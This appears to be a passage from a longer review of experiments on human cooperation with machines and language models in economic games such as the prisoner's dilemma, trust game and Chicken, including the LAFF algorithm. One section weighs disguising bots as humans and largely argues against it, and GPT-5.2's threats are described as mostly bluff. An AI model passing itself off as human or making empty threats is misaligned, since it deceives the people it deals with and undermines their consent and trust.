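A person who cooperates with a program in an experiment may wonder whether anybody benefits. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) reviewed the instructions of 160 earlier experiments and found that 132 didn't explain what happened to the machine's earnings. They then ran an experiment with 1,198 people, of whom 899 made decisions.

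Each decision maker chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with a partner. In one version the partner was passive. In the other, the partner had first made a move that helped or harmed the decision maker. This wasn't a repeated game, because participants got no feedback between choices and only one randomly selected choice counted for payment.

| Partner, and who received the partner's earnings | How often people shared |
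|---|---|
| A person | 30% |
| A machine, with the money going to another participant | 24% |
| A machine, with the money going to its programmer | 24% |
| A machine, with no information about the money | 14% |
| A machine that kept the money | 13% |
| A machine, with the money going to nobody | 9% |

To measure how much people cared about their partner, von Schenk and colleagues estimated a weight β. A decision maker who is ahead of the partner is assumed to maximize

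(1 − β) × own payoff + β × partner's payoff.

Someone who puts weight β on the partner's payoff and 1 − β on their own will give up as much as β/(1 − β) pounds to raise the partner's payoff by one pound. With a human partner, β was 0.35, so people would give up about 54 pence. They would give up about 31 pence for a machine that earned money for a person, and almost nothing for the other machines. People also stopped returning favors when no person stood to gain.

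Participants who weren't told who received the machine's earnings tended to believe what suited them. Afterwards, 42% of them said that nobody did. When von Schenk and colleagues showed the same instructions to 150 people who had no decisions to make, only 18% believed this.

People may therefore cooperate less with machines partly because they doubt that anyone loses when a machine does. But when a person benefits from the machine's earnings, the gap narrows and doesn't close. In follow-up experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for its institution, and people still exploited it in the trust game.

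### When ChatGPT decides for a real person

In the main experiment of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five one-shot games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the decision for another participant. That participant received the money, so there was no doubt about who earned it. Participants without AI support chose one move for the case where ChatGPT decided and one for the case where the person did.

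| Choice | When a person decided | When ChatGPT decided |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the partner in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperating in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Making the most common choice in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |

In the fifth game, where players divide a sum of money, people offered slightly less when ChatGPT would decide whether to accept. Letting participants tailor ChatGPT's decisions to their own personality didn't reduce this difference.

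Guilt alone does not explain these results well. In the Stag Hunt and the coordination game, a player gains nothing by exploiting a cooperative partner, yet people still acted differently towards ChatGPT. They also expected less kindness from it and rated it as less trustworthy, whereas the Americans in the earlier experiments had expected as much from an AI as from a person. Differences in experimental design may explain part of this disagreement. Dvorak and colleagues asked the same people to decide for both kinds of partner, which could prompt them to look for a difference, while Karpus and colleagues gave each participant only one kind and described their AI as being developed to respond to outcomes much as people do.

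### Faces and emotions in a 20-round game

A machine usually lacks the signals that people use to judge whether a stranger is on their side. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) tested whether such signals help in a repeated game. In their study, 945 people in the United States and Japan played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner described as either another participant or an autonomous machine. Every partner was actually the same program, which defected in the first round and then played tit-for-tat.

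The partner appeared as a virtual face typical of either the participant's own country or the other one. Some faces showed cooperative emotions, with joy after mutual cooperation and regret after the program exploited the participant. Others showed competitive emotions, with joy and regret swapped, and the rest stayed neutral. The program defected in the first round, so anyone who cooperated in that round was exploited and then saw regret, joy or a neutral face.

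When the partner's face was from the other country, people cooperated in 41% of rounds with a supposed human and 34% with a supposed machine. That gap disappeared if the face showed cooperative emotions. When the face was from the participant's own country, there was no significant gap. This is limited evidence for an effect of culture, because the first gap was only just significant (*p* = 0.042) and de Melo and Terada analyzed the two groups separately, without reporting a direct test of whether the gaps differed.

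The emotions had a larger effect than the label. People cooperated in about 45% of rounds with partners that showed cooperative emotions and 29% with those that showed competitive ones. In a repeated game, an expression of regret suggests that the partner might not defect again. The faces may therefore have worked more by helping people guess the machine's next move than by making the machine seem human.

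De Melo and Terada found no significant difference between Japanese and American participants, unlike in the one-shot games, so it is too early to tell designers that the machine penalty doesn't exist in Japan.

### Fair, selfish and altruistic agents

A language model can explain its intentions in words. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 students in China play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Before each choice, both players sent two messages. Players knew they would get a new partner each round, so the experiment was a series of one-shot games in which they couldn't reward or punish the same partner later.

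Some students played with one another, and others played with agents built on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The researchers gave each agent one of three personas but never told it whether to cooperate or keep promises. The table covers the students who knew whether their partners were human. It shows how much their cooperation with agents differed from cooperation between two students, in standard deviations (SD).

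| Persona | What the agent aimed for | Did it keep promises to cooperate? | Students' cooperation compared with human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | A balance of its own and the joint payoff, slightly favoring its own | Usually | 0.11 SD lower, not significant |
| Cooperative | The highest joint payoff | Always | 0.52 SD lower |
| Selfish | The highest payoff for itself | Often not | 0.97 SD lower |

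Only the fair agents got about as much cooperation as people did. But groups of 144 students are too small to rule out a remaining penalty of about a third of a standard deviation. Part of the penalty also remained in broken promises. Students reached more agreements with fair agents than with one another, but they broke their word to the agents more often.

Students cooperated less with the cooperative agents than with people, as happened with the benevolent AI in the trust game, even though they rated the agents as more trustworthy and likable. After a few rounds, students could see that these agents always cooperated, so defecting was profitable and safe. Fair agents sometimes defected after agreeing to cooperate, mostly to avoid risk or an unequal outcome, according to people who read the agents' recorded reasoning.

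Wang and colleagues found that students cooperated most with the fair agents, which occasionally broke promises. This correlation doesn't show that designers should make agents break promises, because the fair agents also wrote different messages, and students who met them expected more cooperation from other participants. This expectation was the best predictor of whether a student cooperated.

Half of the students knew only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans", and the main results were the same for them. Students therefore seem to have reacted largely to how the selfish and cooperative agents behaved, not just to the label. The experiment is good evidence that a fair agent can get roughly as much cooperation as a person, but weaker evidence about how much cooperation an agent loses by disclosing that it is a machine.

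### Does experience remove the penalty?

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the label shrank over fifty rounds with S++. They also told another 190 people that their partner was a bot and that, according to the data, people do better if they treat it like a human. These participants behaved much like those who hadn't received the advice.

But S++ isn't a very consistent partner. It changes strategy when its payoffs are too low, and people's defections gave it many occasions to do so. A partner whose rule never changes may be easier to get used to. In the 500-round extortion games described earlier, people who knew that they faced a program came to cooperate more. But that program was exploiting them, so the result gives little reason to hope that experience will reward good behavior.

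Ordinary familiarity with AI doesn't seem to be enough to reduce the penalty. In the one-shot games with ChatGPT, participants who had used ChatGPT before didn't show a significantly smaller penalty.

People may learn more if they can compare partners. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, ran three experiments with 975 people in which participants chose between human partners and bots built on a language model. The bots behaved more generously than the people did. When participants weren't told which partners were bots, they didn't favor the bots, partly because they credited people with the bots' good behavior. When they were told, they chose the bots less often at first but gradually came to prefer them as they learned what each kind of partner was like.

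Incentives can also increase cooperation with machines. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines*, studied a repeated game in which nearly 2,000 people decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Allowing only rewards or only punishments between players raised cooperation with supposed machines, but people still cooperated less with them than with supposed humans. The difference disappeared only when players could use both. Conversation may also be enough to eliminate it. Anwar and Georgalos found that people who could chat in a repeated game cooperated no less with GPT-5.2 than with another person.

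The repeated games gave mixed results. People kept cooperating less with a silent, changeable program, but researchers did not find this drop when the partner could talk or signal that it would cooperate. None of the experiments had people play with the same agent for months.

### Could hiding the machine's identity be justified?

The argument for hiding a machine partner's identity is that both sides may gain. In the games with S++, people who cooperated more also earned more (correlation 0.58). *Human-Machine Interactions*, a statement by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, gives the example of a help desk run by bots, which might solve callers' problems faster if the callers thought the bots were people.

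Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare hiding that a partner is a bot to having musicians audition for an orchestra behind a screen, so that the jury can't be swayed by who is playing. But they point out that blind auditions make hiring fairer as well as better, whereas a disguised bot may get better results but undermine people's autonomy and dignity.

Consent is also a problem, because a bot can't ask a caller for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine. People would have to agree in advance to a general policy that lets machines deceive them in certain situations. In Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued instead that people should have a right to know they are dealing with a machine in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

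If machines are disguised and nobody can be sure who is human, Karpus and colleagues warn, people may start to treat one another as they now treat machines. In the games with ChatGPT, however, participants who couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT had made the decision cooperated about as much as they did with a known person, although they expected others to hand decisions to ChatGPT. But these were single encounters in an experiment, and attitudes could change if disguised machines became common. Secrecy also slightly raised the rate at which people let ChatGPT decide for them, from 38% to 41%.

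The case for deception is weaker if honest methods work as well. Disclosing that S++ was a machine lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points in a game without messages. In the 20-round game, the difference in cooperation between cooperative and competitive expressions was about 16 points. A designer can choose these expressions without lying about whether the agent is a machine, provided that they match what the agent will do. A designer can also tell people truthfully who receives the agent's earnings. Disguise is a particularly poor choice for a long relationship, because the agent has to maintain it the whole time, and a person who discovers it has good reason to doubt the agent's promises.

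## What kind of partner is a language model?

Unlike S++ and most of the other agents described so far, a language model has no rules that somebody wrote for playing games. Companies train it on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and then to follow instructions. That text probably includes a good deal about the prisoner's dilemma, but the model's strategy appears only when someone describes a game to it and asks for a move.

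### From a description to a move

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 and several other models play ten-round games. Software described the payoffs in words, listed what both players had done in earlier rounds, and asked the model to choose one of two options. The model replied with a letter, and the software added the result of the round to the text before asking again.

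A language model doesn't change during the game, whereas a Q-learner updates its table after every round. The language model can react to its partner only because its prompt includes the earlier rounds, so its strategy depends partly on how the prompt is worded. It may also give different answers to the same prompt, because it samples each word from a probability distribution.

### Inferring the rule

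Researchers can estimate a model's strategy from its moves in complete games, as they do with people, but they learn little from those moves if neither player ever defects. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided this problem by telling a model what both players had done in the previous round and asking for its next move. They repeated each question 50 times. The options had the neutral names L and R, and the payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0.

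The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Meta's Llama 3.3. Where a model's answers varied, the table gives the share that were cooperative.

| Model | First round | Both cooperated | Only the model cooperated | Only the partner cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
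| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | Cooperates | Defects | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| GPT-5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | 54% | Cooperates |
| Llama 3.3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 26% | 98% | 56% |

GPT-4o plays grim trigger, Gemini 2.5 Pro is close to win-stay lose-shift, and Llama 3.3 resembles generous tit-for-tat. Claude Sonnet 4 plays tit-for-tat, except that it cooperates after both players have defected. Pal and colleagues call this rule Forgiver.

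The change helps two players escape from mutual defection, but it also makes the rule exploitable in short games. As with win-stay lose-shift, a partner who always defects alternately earns 5 points and 1 point. If each round has a 50% chance of being the last, constant defection earns 7.33 points on average and constant cooperation earns 6. Claude Sonnet 4 kept to Forgiver even when Pal and colleagues told it each round had this chance of being the last. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the expected game got shorter.

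The models also mostly kept cooperating when the number of rounds was known. In games of exactly ten rounds between models, only GPT-5 defected in the last round, where defection earns more whatever the partner does. No model defected earlier, although by the standard argument both players in a fixed-length game should defect from the start.

These inferred rules are limited because they describe how a model reacts to a single past round. When Pal and colleagues described two past rounds to Claude Sonnet 4, it sometimes defected after a round of mutual cooperation because its partner had exploited it in the round before that, whereas Forgiver would have cooperated. In a real game the model usually sees the whole history, so its behavior may differ again.

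### One sentence can change the strategy

Pal and colleagues also added single sentences to the prompt. When told to maximize their own points, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defected almost every time, Llama 3.3 played grim trigger, and GPT-5 played a partly random version of win-stay lose-shift. When asked for fair outcomes instead, all five models adopted rules similar to Forgiver. The instruction "Be a saint" made four of them cooperate unconditionally.

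A company could easily give an agent the first of these instructions, since it is close to telling Luna to make a profit. The instruction can backfire in a repeated game, because constant defection earns little from a partner who reciprocates.

Such an instruction doesn't always have the same effect, though. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also told models to maximize their own points, and those models often cooperated in repeated games. They used mostly newer models and let most of them reason in writing before choosing, whereas Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter without an explanation. Either difference could explain the result. The fair, cooperative and selfish GPT-4 personas in the previous section also show how much a prompt can change one model's play.

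### Do language models forgive?

GPT-4's reputation for being unforgiving comes from a simple test. Akata and colleagues paired it in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected until the end. Mutual cooperation earned each player 8 points a round, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player got 0, so GPT-4 finished with 90 points and its partner with 10. If GPT-4 had cooperated throughout, it would have earned 72 and its partner 82.

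GPT-4 thus earned more by not forgiving, but only because this partner never retaliated. Against tit-for-tat, permanent defection would have earned it 5 points per round. GPT-4 still did not forgive when Akata and colleagues renamed the options, changed their order and replaced points with dollars. It started cooperating again when they told it that the other player could make mistakes. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber found that people also become more lenient when they know that mistakes are possible.

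The rules in the table suggest how later models might respond to the same test. Claude Sonnet 4 would retaliate once and then go back to cooperating. Llama 3.3 would almost always be cooperating again by the third round, and GPT-5 would have about an even chance of resuming cooperation in each round from the third onward. GPT-4o would never cooperate again, and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever would.

A model's age is a poor guide to how forgiving it is. In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello found that the older Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more forgiving than people usually are, while Llama 3 tended to exploit its partner.

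### Language models against classical strategies

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) had language models play against 240 strategies from the research literature, including tit-for-tat. Some games lasted 50 rounds, and others had a 5% chance of ending after each round. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies. The models usually cooperated with cooperative partners and defected more against hostile ones.

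This is weak evidence that language models play well. Singh and colleagues mainly report how often the models beat their partners and by how much, whereas Axelrod ranked programs by average payoff. The two measures can give opposite results, since a program that always defects never finishes behind its partner but can still earn very little.

The prompt also described the game as an iterated prisoner's dilemma, so the models could draw on published advice about it. The paper doesn't name the models, so readers can't tell which ones the result applies to.

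Its comparison with people is even weaker. Ten people took part, and the paper makes contradictory statements about whether they adapted faster than the models when a partner changed its strategy. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. In the 5-3-1-0 game, a player who cooperates in 81% of rounds can average at most about 3.4 points per round, but the paper reports 4.25 for a model with that cooperation rate.

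Researchers from King's College London and the University of Oxford entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in a larger set of tournaments, alongside strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The Decoder describes these tournaments, which produced more than 30,000 decisions, in *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*. The models differed clearly from one another, which is consistent with the variety that Pal and colleagues found.

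### People playing with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos tested whether people will cooperate with a language model, which tournaments between programs can't show. They ran the experiment with 234 participants at two British universities between March and June 2026. Each participant played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Every round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other got nothing.

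In three conditions, participants knew their partner was an AI chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.2. They could not chat with it in the first condition, could chat for three minutes before the first round in the second, and could chat for two minutes before every round in the third. In the fourth condition, two people played each other and chatted before every round. The chatbot had no memory of earlier games, so participants met a new partner each time.

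| | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, opening chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Another person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 72 | 54 | 54 |
| How often participants cooperated | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Rounds in which both players cooperated | 45% | 81% | 83% | 69% |

One exchange of messages raised people's cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further chats added almost nothing. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of 89% to 100% of games whether or not it could chat, so its own behavior explains little of this rise. Without chat, only 50% to 65% of people cooperated in the first round, depending on the game, compared with 85% to 93% when they could chat every round.

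People who didn't trust the chatbot when it couldn't chat earned less. GPT-5.2 played much like tit-for-tat, so a person could expect about 30 × 5 = 150 points per game by always cooperating, but only about 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 by always defecting. Some people seem to have learned this, since mutual cooperation without chat rose from 34% of rounds in the first three games to 52% in the last three.

Cooperation was at least as high with GPT-5.2 as with another person. People's own cooperation rate was 8 points higher with GPT-5.2, a borderline significant difference (*p* = 0.051) that shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The difference in mutual cooperation was larger because it also depends on the partner's moves, and GPT-5.2 rarely defected unless the person had done so first.

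Two differences between the conditions complicate the comparisons. Pairs of people had only 40 seconds to chat, while people paired with GPT-5.2 had longer to allow for delays in its replies. Anwar and Georgalos also ran the two chat conditions with GPT-5.2 in Lancaster and the other two conditions in Birmingham, so differences between the groups of students could have affected the results. Such differences are unlikely to explain a 35-point rise, but they could easily matter for an 8-point gap.

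### Why did one chat suffice?

In the opening chats, GPT-5.2 stated an identifiable rule for the whole game 98% of the time, and about half of its statements described tit-for-tat. Only 21% of people's contributions included such a rule. A person who read the chatbot's rule knew what would follow a defection and so had less reason to fear cooperating.

However, people can cooperate without stating an explicit rule. When people chatted with one another, half of their messages were no more than about two words long and only 3% stated a rule, yet they cooperated 76% of the time. The experiment had no human pairs who couldn't chat, so we can't tell how much the messages helped.

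Talking more often can be useful when both partners are people. In an earlier experiment by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler with the same payoffs and chance of another round, people cooperated 79% of the time after an opening chat and 90% when they could chat every round. That game replaced about one move in ten with its opposite, which gave people more misunderstandings to clear up. Another reason for the difference, Anwar and Georgalos suggest, is that GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation so reliably that people had little to renegotiate.

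### Did people cooperate unconditionally?

Anwar and Georgalos estimated which strategies best fit people's moves, using the method described earlier for experiments between people.

| People's estimated strategy | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, opening chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Another person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
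| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay lose-shift or a two-round punishment | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

Most clearly, constant defection almost disappeared once people could chat. With chat every round, people also seem to have used tit-for-tat less and unconditional cooperation more with GPT-5.2 than with human partners. The drop in tit-for-tat is statistically significant, but the rise in unconditional cooperation could be due to chance (*p* = 0.062).

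Even the significant difference doesn't prove that people would have let GPT-5.2 exploit them. The cooperative strategies differ only in their moves after a defection, and when people chatted with GPT-5.2 every round, just 16% of rounds came after a defection in the same game. Many of the people who seemed to cooperate unconditionally may never have had anything to retaliate against.

### How GPT-5.2 handled defections

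Cooperation broke down in 64% of the games without chat, 27% of those with an opening chat and 32% of those with chat every round. The person defected first in 99.6%, 82% and 95% of these breakdowns, respectively. Without chat, GPT-5.2 nearly always retaliated, for 2.4 rounds on average and often until the game ended. People retaliated less often and for shorter periods.

GPT-5.2 may still have been more forgiving than GPT-4. A tit-for-tat player keeps defecting for as long as its partner does, so long punishments may just reflect people who kept defecting. In games that last five rounds on average, a punishment can also easily last until the end. People's leniency is hard to interpret too, because GPT-5.2 mostly defected in response to their defections.

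With chat every round, the average punishment fell to 0.85 rounds. Anwar and Georgalos also found that players who promised to cooperate if their partner cooperated kept that promise in 94% of cases after an opening chat and 98% with chat every round. But players who threatened to punish defection did so only half the time when their partner had just defected.

GPT-5.2 wrote almost all of the promises and threats. With chat every round, 64% of its contributions contained a threat, compared with fewer than 2% of people's. Anwar and Georgalos describe the threats as largely bluff. They also suggest that people feel bound by promises even to a machine, but with chat every round people stated an identifiable rule only 26 times and followed it 22 times, which is too little evidence to show how they treat promises to a machine.

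A dropped threat wasn't necessarily a bluff either. The person could apologize or propose a new agreement before each move, and GPT-5.2 may have accepted.

Threats that GPT-5.2 carried out half the time could still deter defection. A person who defects once gains 37 − 30 = 7 points. In the next round, which happens with probability 0.8, the person loses 30 points if GPT-5.2 retaliates. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 30 = 12 points, more than the gain. By the same calculation, GPT-5.2 could forgive up to 71% of single defections before defecting became profitable.

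### Other experiments with people

Akata and colleagues also had people play with GPT-4, which either chose its move directly or first predicted the person's next move, depending on the prompt. When it predicted first, there was more mutual cooperation and better coordination, and people more often believed that it was human.

Anwar and Georgalos mention two more studies with results similar to theirs. Jiang, Wang and Hui found that play between people and language models was broadly cooperative in games of fixed length. Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov found that communication increased people's cooperation with language models in one-shot games.

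### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Companies train many recent models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some evidence suggests that these reasoning models are worse at cooperating. Tewolde summarizes two studies from 2025 in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*. Li and Shirado found that models optimized for stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models became free-riders in repeated games about paying into a common fund.

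*CoopEval* suggests that reasoning is only part of the explanation. Tewolde and colleagues had six versions of language models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, in every combination of partners. They rescaled payoffs so that 0 is what players get when everyone defects and 1 is what they get when everyone cooperates. The table compares single games with repeated games that had an 80% chance of another round.

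| Model | Single game | Repeated game, same partner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 |

In single games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it was a reasoning model. GPT-4o, the oldest of them, cooperated about half the time in most games, and its score is negative because the others defected when it cooperated. The most direct test of reasoning is Gemini 3 Flash, which played both with and without it. Turning reasoning on made little difference in either kind of game.

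Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train even ordinary models on text written by reasoning models. If so, switching off a model's reasoning wouldn't remove the effect of that training, and the earlier studies' explanation for the defection could still be right.

The prompt matters here too, because the models' instructions were to maximize their own points, which in a single prisoner's dilemma means defecting. In their written reasoning during the repeated games, the models mostly justified their moves by self-interest and equilibrium play. A model that cooperates for such reasons can still be a good long-term partner, as long as its partner can respond to a defection. When the partner can't respond, the model may defect, as GPT-5 did in the last of ten rounds.

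GPT-5.2 defected in single games with other models but opened with cooperation in nearly every game with people. The games with people were repeated and had only two players, which helps explain the difference. But repetition alone doesn't guarantee cooperation, since Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues saw free-riding in repeated games too. Reciprocity works less well in a group game because a player who stops contributing to punish one free-rider also hurts everyone else.

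### Other games, other partners and later models

GPT-5.2 often defected in the first round of two other repeated games, even when it would meet the same partners again. In the first, from *CoopEval*, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, except that the player who named it gets $2 extra and the other gets $2 less. The second is a three-player game about a common fund. GPT-5.2's friendly openings with people in the prisoner's dilemma therefore don't show that it generally opens cooperatively.

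GPT-4 struggled to take turns in one of the games that Akata and colleagues used. The two players earn points only if they choose the same option, and each prefers a different one. When they match, the player who prefers that option gets 10 points and the other gets 7. GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option while its partner alternated, so they matched in only half the rounds. It averaged 5 points per round, whereas taking turns would have earned each player 8.5. GPT-4 could predict what its partner would do, but it usually didn't act on its predictions unless it was prompted to predict before choosing.

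Unlike people, some small models do not cooperate more with a lasting partner than with strangers. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, ran five small open models for 100 rounds each and compared them with data from earlier experiments, in which people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both versions, and Llama 3.1 and Phi Mini cooperated more when partners changed. Each condition was run only once, so the exact rates are unreliable. The larger models in *CoopEval* did respond to the difference. Their average score fell from 0.59 to 0.32 when partners changed every round, although they could see how each new partner had recently played.

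Results from one version of a model may not hold for the next. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o permanently stopped cooperating after a defection, GPT-5 often returned to cooperation, and GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat with people. The studies used different prompts and partners, so these differences don't show a steady trend towards forgiveness. Anwar and Georgalos used a fixed version of GPT-5.2 from December 2025 so that others could repeat the experiment with the same model. A company that replaces the model behind its agent may unintentionally change the agent's strategy, and people who deal with the agent would have to learn the new strategy from its moves.

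## Can an agent adapt to its partner without being exploited?

People who learn how an agent plays can use that knowledge against it. If an agent always ends up playing the best response to its partner's strategy, the partner can choose a strategy that steers the agent. In *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022) designed an algorithm that adapts to several kinds of partner without giving them a reason to insist on an unfair share.

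### A commitment in Chicken

DiGiovanni and Tewari explain the problem with the following version of Chicken, in which the agent's payoff comes first.

| | Partner swerves | Partner holds course |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| Agent holds course | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

The egalitarian solution is to take turns swerving, which gives each player an average of 0.625 per round. But if the partner holds course in every round, the agent earns 0.25 by swerving and nothing by holding course too. An agent that learns best responses will therefore swerve, and the partner will earn 1 per round.

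A partner who holds course without knowing the agent's algorithm takes a risk, because both players get nothing for as long as the agent also holds course. Knowing the algorithm removes much of that risk. If the agent gives way after *n* rounds of a *T*-round game, holding course earns the partner *T* − *n* points, while taking turns earns 0.625*T*. Holding course therefore earns more if *n* is less than 0.375*T*, which allows up to 18 crashes in a 50-round game.

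The agent can remove this incentive by sticking to its half of the turn-taking, swerving in odd rounds and holding course in even ones. A partner who always holds course then earns 1 and 0 in alternate rounds, for an average of 0.5, which is less than the 0.625 from taking turns. While the partner keeps this up, the agent averages only 0.125, half of what it would earn by swerving every round. To avoid this loss, the agent needs its partner to know in advance that always holding course will earn less than taking turns.

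An agent that always took turns would be safe in this game, but it would gain nothing from a partner who was willing to swerve every time. S++ can take advantage of such a partner, but it also learns to give in to Bully. DiGiovanni and Tewari wanted an algorithm that could exploit the willing partner without giving in to Bully.

### How LAFF works

The algorithm LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly) works through its experts in a fixed order, from the highest target payoff to the lowest.

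| Stage | Expert | What it does | Target in Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditional Follower | Learns the best response by Q-learning, unless this earns less than a fair payoff | 1 |
| 2 | Bully Leader | Insists on the outcome best for the agent that the partner would still accept | 1 |
| 3 | Conditional Follower | As in stage 1 | 0.625 |
| 4 | Egalitarian Leader | Plays its half of the egalitarian solution and punishes departures from it | 0.625 |
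| 5 | Conditional Follower | As in stage 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | Conditional Maximin | Plays the maximin strategy, unless the partner earns more than a fair payoff | None |

LAFF uses each expert for at least one block of rounds. After every block, it compares its average payoff from that expert with the target. If the average is too low for bad luck or slow learning to explain, LAFF moves to the next stage and doesn't go back.

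LAFF tests for exploitation more often, several times within each block. The Conditional Follower compares its average payoff with a fairness threshold, which DiGiovanni and Tewari set at the agent's egalitarian payoff. If the average is clearly below the threshold, LAFF stops looking for a best response and switches to the Egalitarian Leader, which also replaces the Conditional Follower in any later stage. Conditional Maximin checks the partner's payoff instead. If the partner earns more than its egalitarian payoff while the agent plays safe, LAFF enforces the egalitarian solution for the rest of the game.

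The Egalitarian Leader uses the mildest punishment that works. In Chicken it needs none, because any departure from turn-taking already lowers the partner's payoff by at least 0.25. In the 5-3-1-0 prisoner's dilemma, one round of punishment would only cancel a defector's gain, so LAFF defects until the partner has cooperated twice in a row.

When its partner in Chicken always holds course, LAFF first learns to swerve and earns about 0.25. This is far below the 0.625 average that each player would earn by taking turns, so LAFF starts to enforce turn-taking, and the partner's average falls to 0.5. LAFF's payoff is still below every target, so it works through the remaining stages. At the bullying stage, both players hold course and earn nothing. At the last stage, LAFF swerves, detects that the partner is earning 1, and returns to turn-taking permanently. Apart from two short periods in which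 LAFF swerves every time, the partner never averages more than 0.5.

### What LAFF guarantees

DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that in a long game LAFF very probably averages close to a benchmark, which depends on the partner.

| Partner | LAFF's benchmark |
|---|---|
| Follows a fixed rule with a short memory | The best average that any strategy could earn, provided it is at least the fairness threshold |
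| Learns best responses and accepts any offer | The payoff from successful bullying |
| Learns best responses but insists on a fair share | The egalitarian payoff |
| Behaves unpredictably | The maximin value |

LAFF approaches these benchmarks about as fast as its Q-learning algorithm would learn in an unchanging environment. This is slow, because halving the average shortfall takes roughly eight times as many rounds.

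LAFF's second guarantee is that a partner who follows a fixed rule denying LAFF a fair payoff very probably can't average more than its own egalitarian payoff in the long run, which is what a fair agreement would earn it.

Both guarantees assume that the players know the whole payoff table and can use a shared random signal, like a coin toss, to decide whose turn it is. A partner with a fixed rule must make every possible move at least occasionally. The guarantee against exploitation also requires an egalitarian solution that LAFF can enforce with a short punishment. The maximin benchmark doesn't apply to unpredictable partners who do very well while the agent plays safe, because LAFF treats them as exploiters.

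The guarantee against exploitation also doesn't cover partners who change their rule during the game. DiGiovanni and Tewari couldn't work out the best response to LAFF, so they ruled out only the most common kind of exploitation.

### A tournament over eleven games

DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF in a tournament with seven other algorithms. Every pair played 11 games, some of which gave the two players different payoffs. The table shows average payoffs over 50 trials for four of the algorithms, with player 1's payoff first.

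| Player 1 | Player 2: LAFF | Player 2: S++ | Player 2: Q-learning | Player 2: Bully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFF | 0.77, 0.74 | 0.87, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.66 | 0.55, 0.61 |
| S++ | 0.71, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.76 | 0.82, 0.76 | 0.65, 0.77 |
| Q-learning | 0.71, 0.84 | 0.82, 0.77 | 0.83, 0.74 | 0.68, 0.85 |
| Bully | 0.61, 0.49 | 0.86, 0.61 | 0.91, 0.63 | 0.48, 0.44 |

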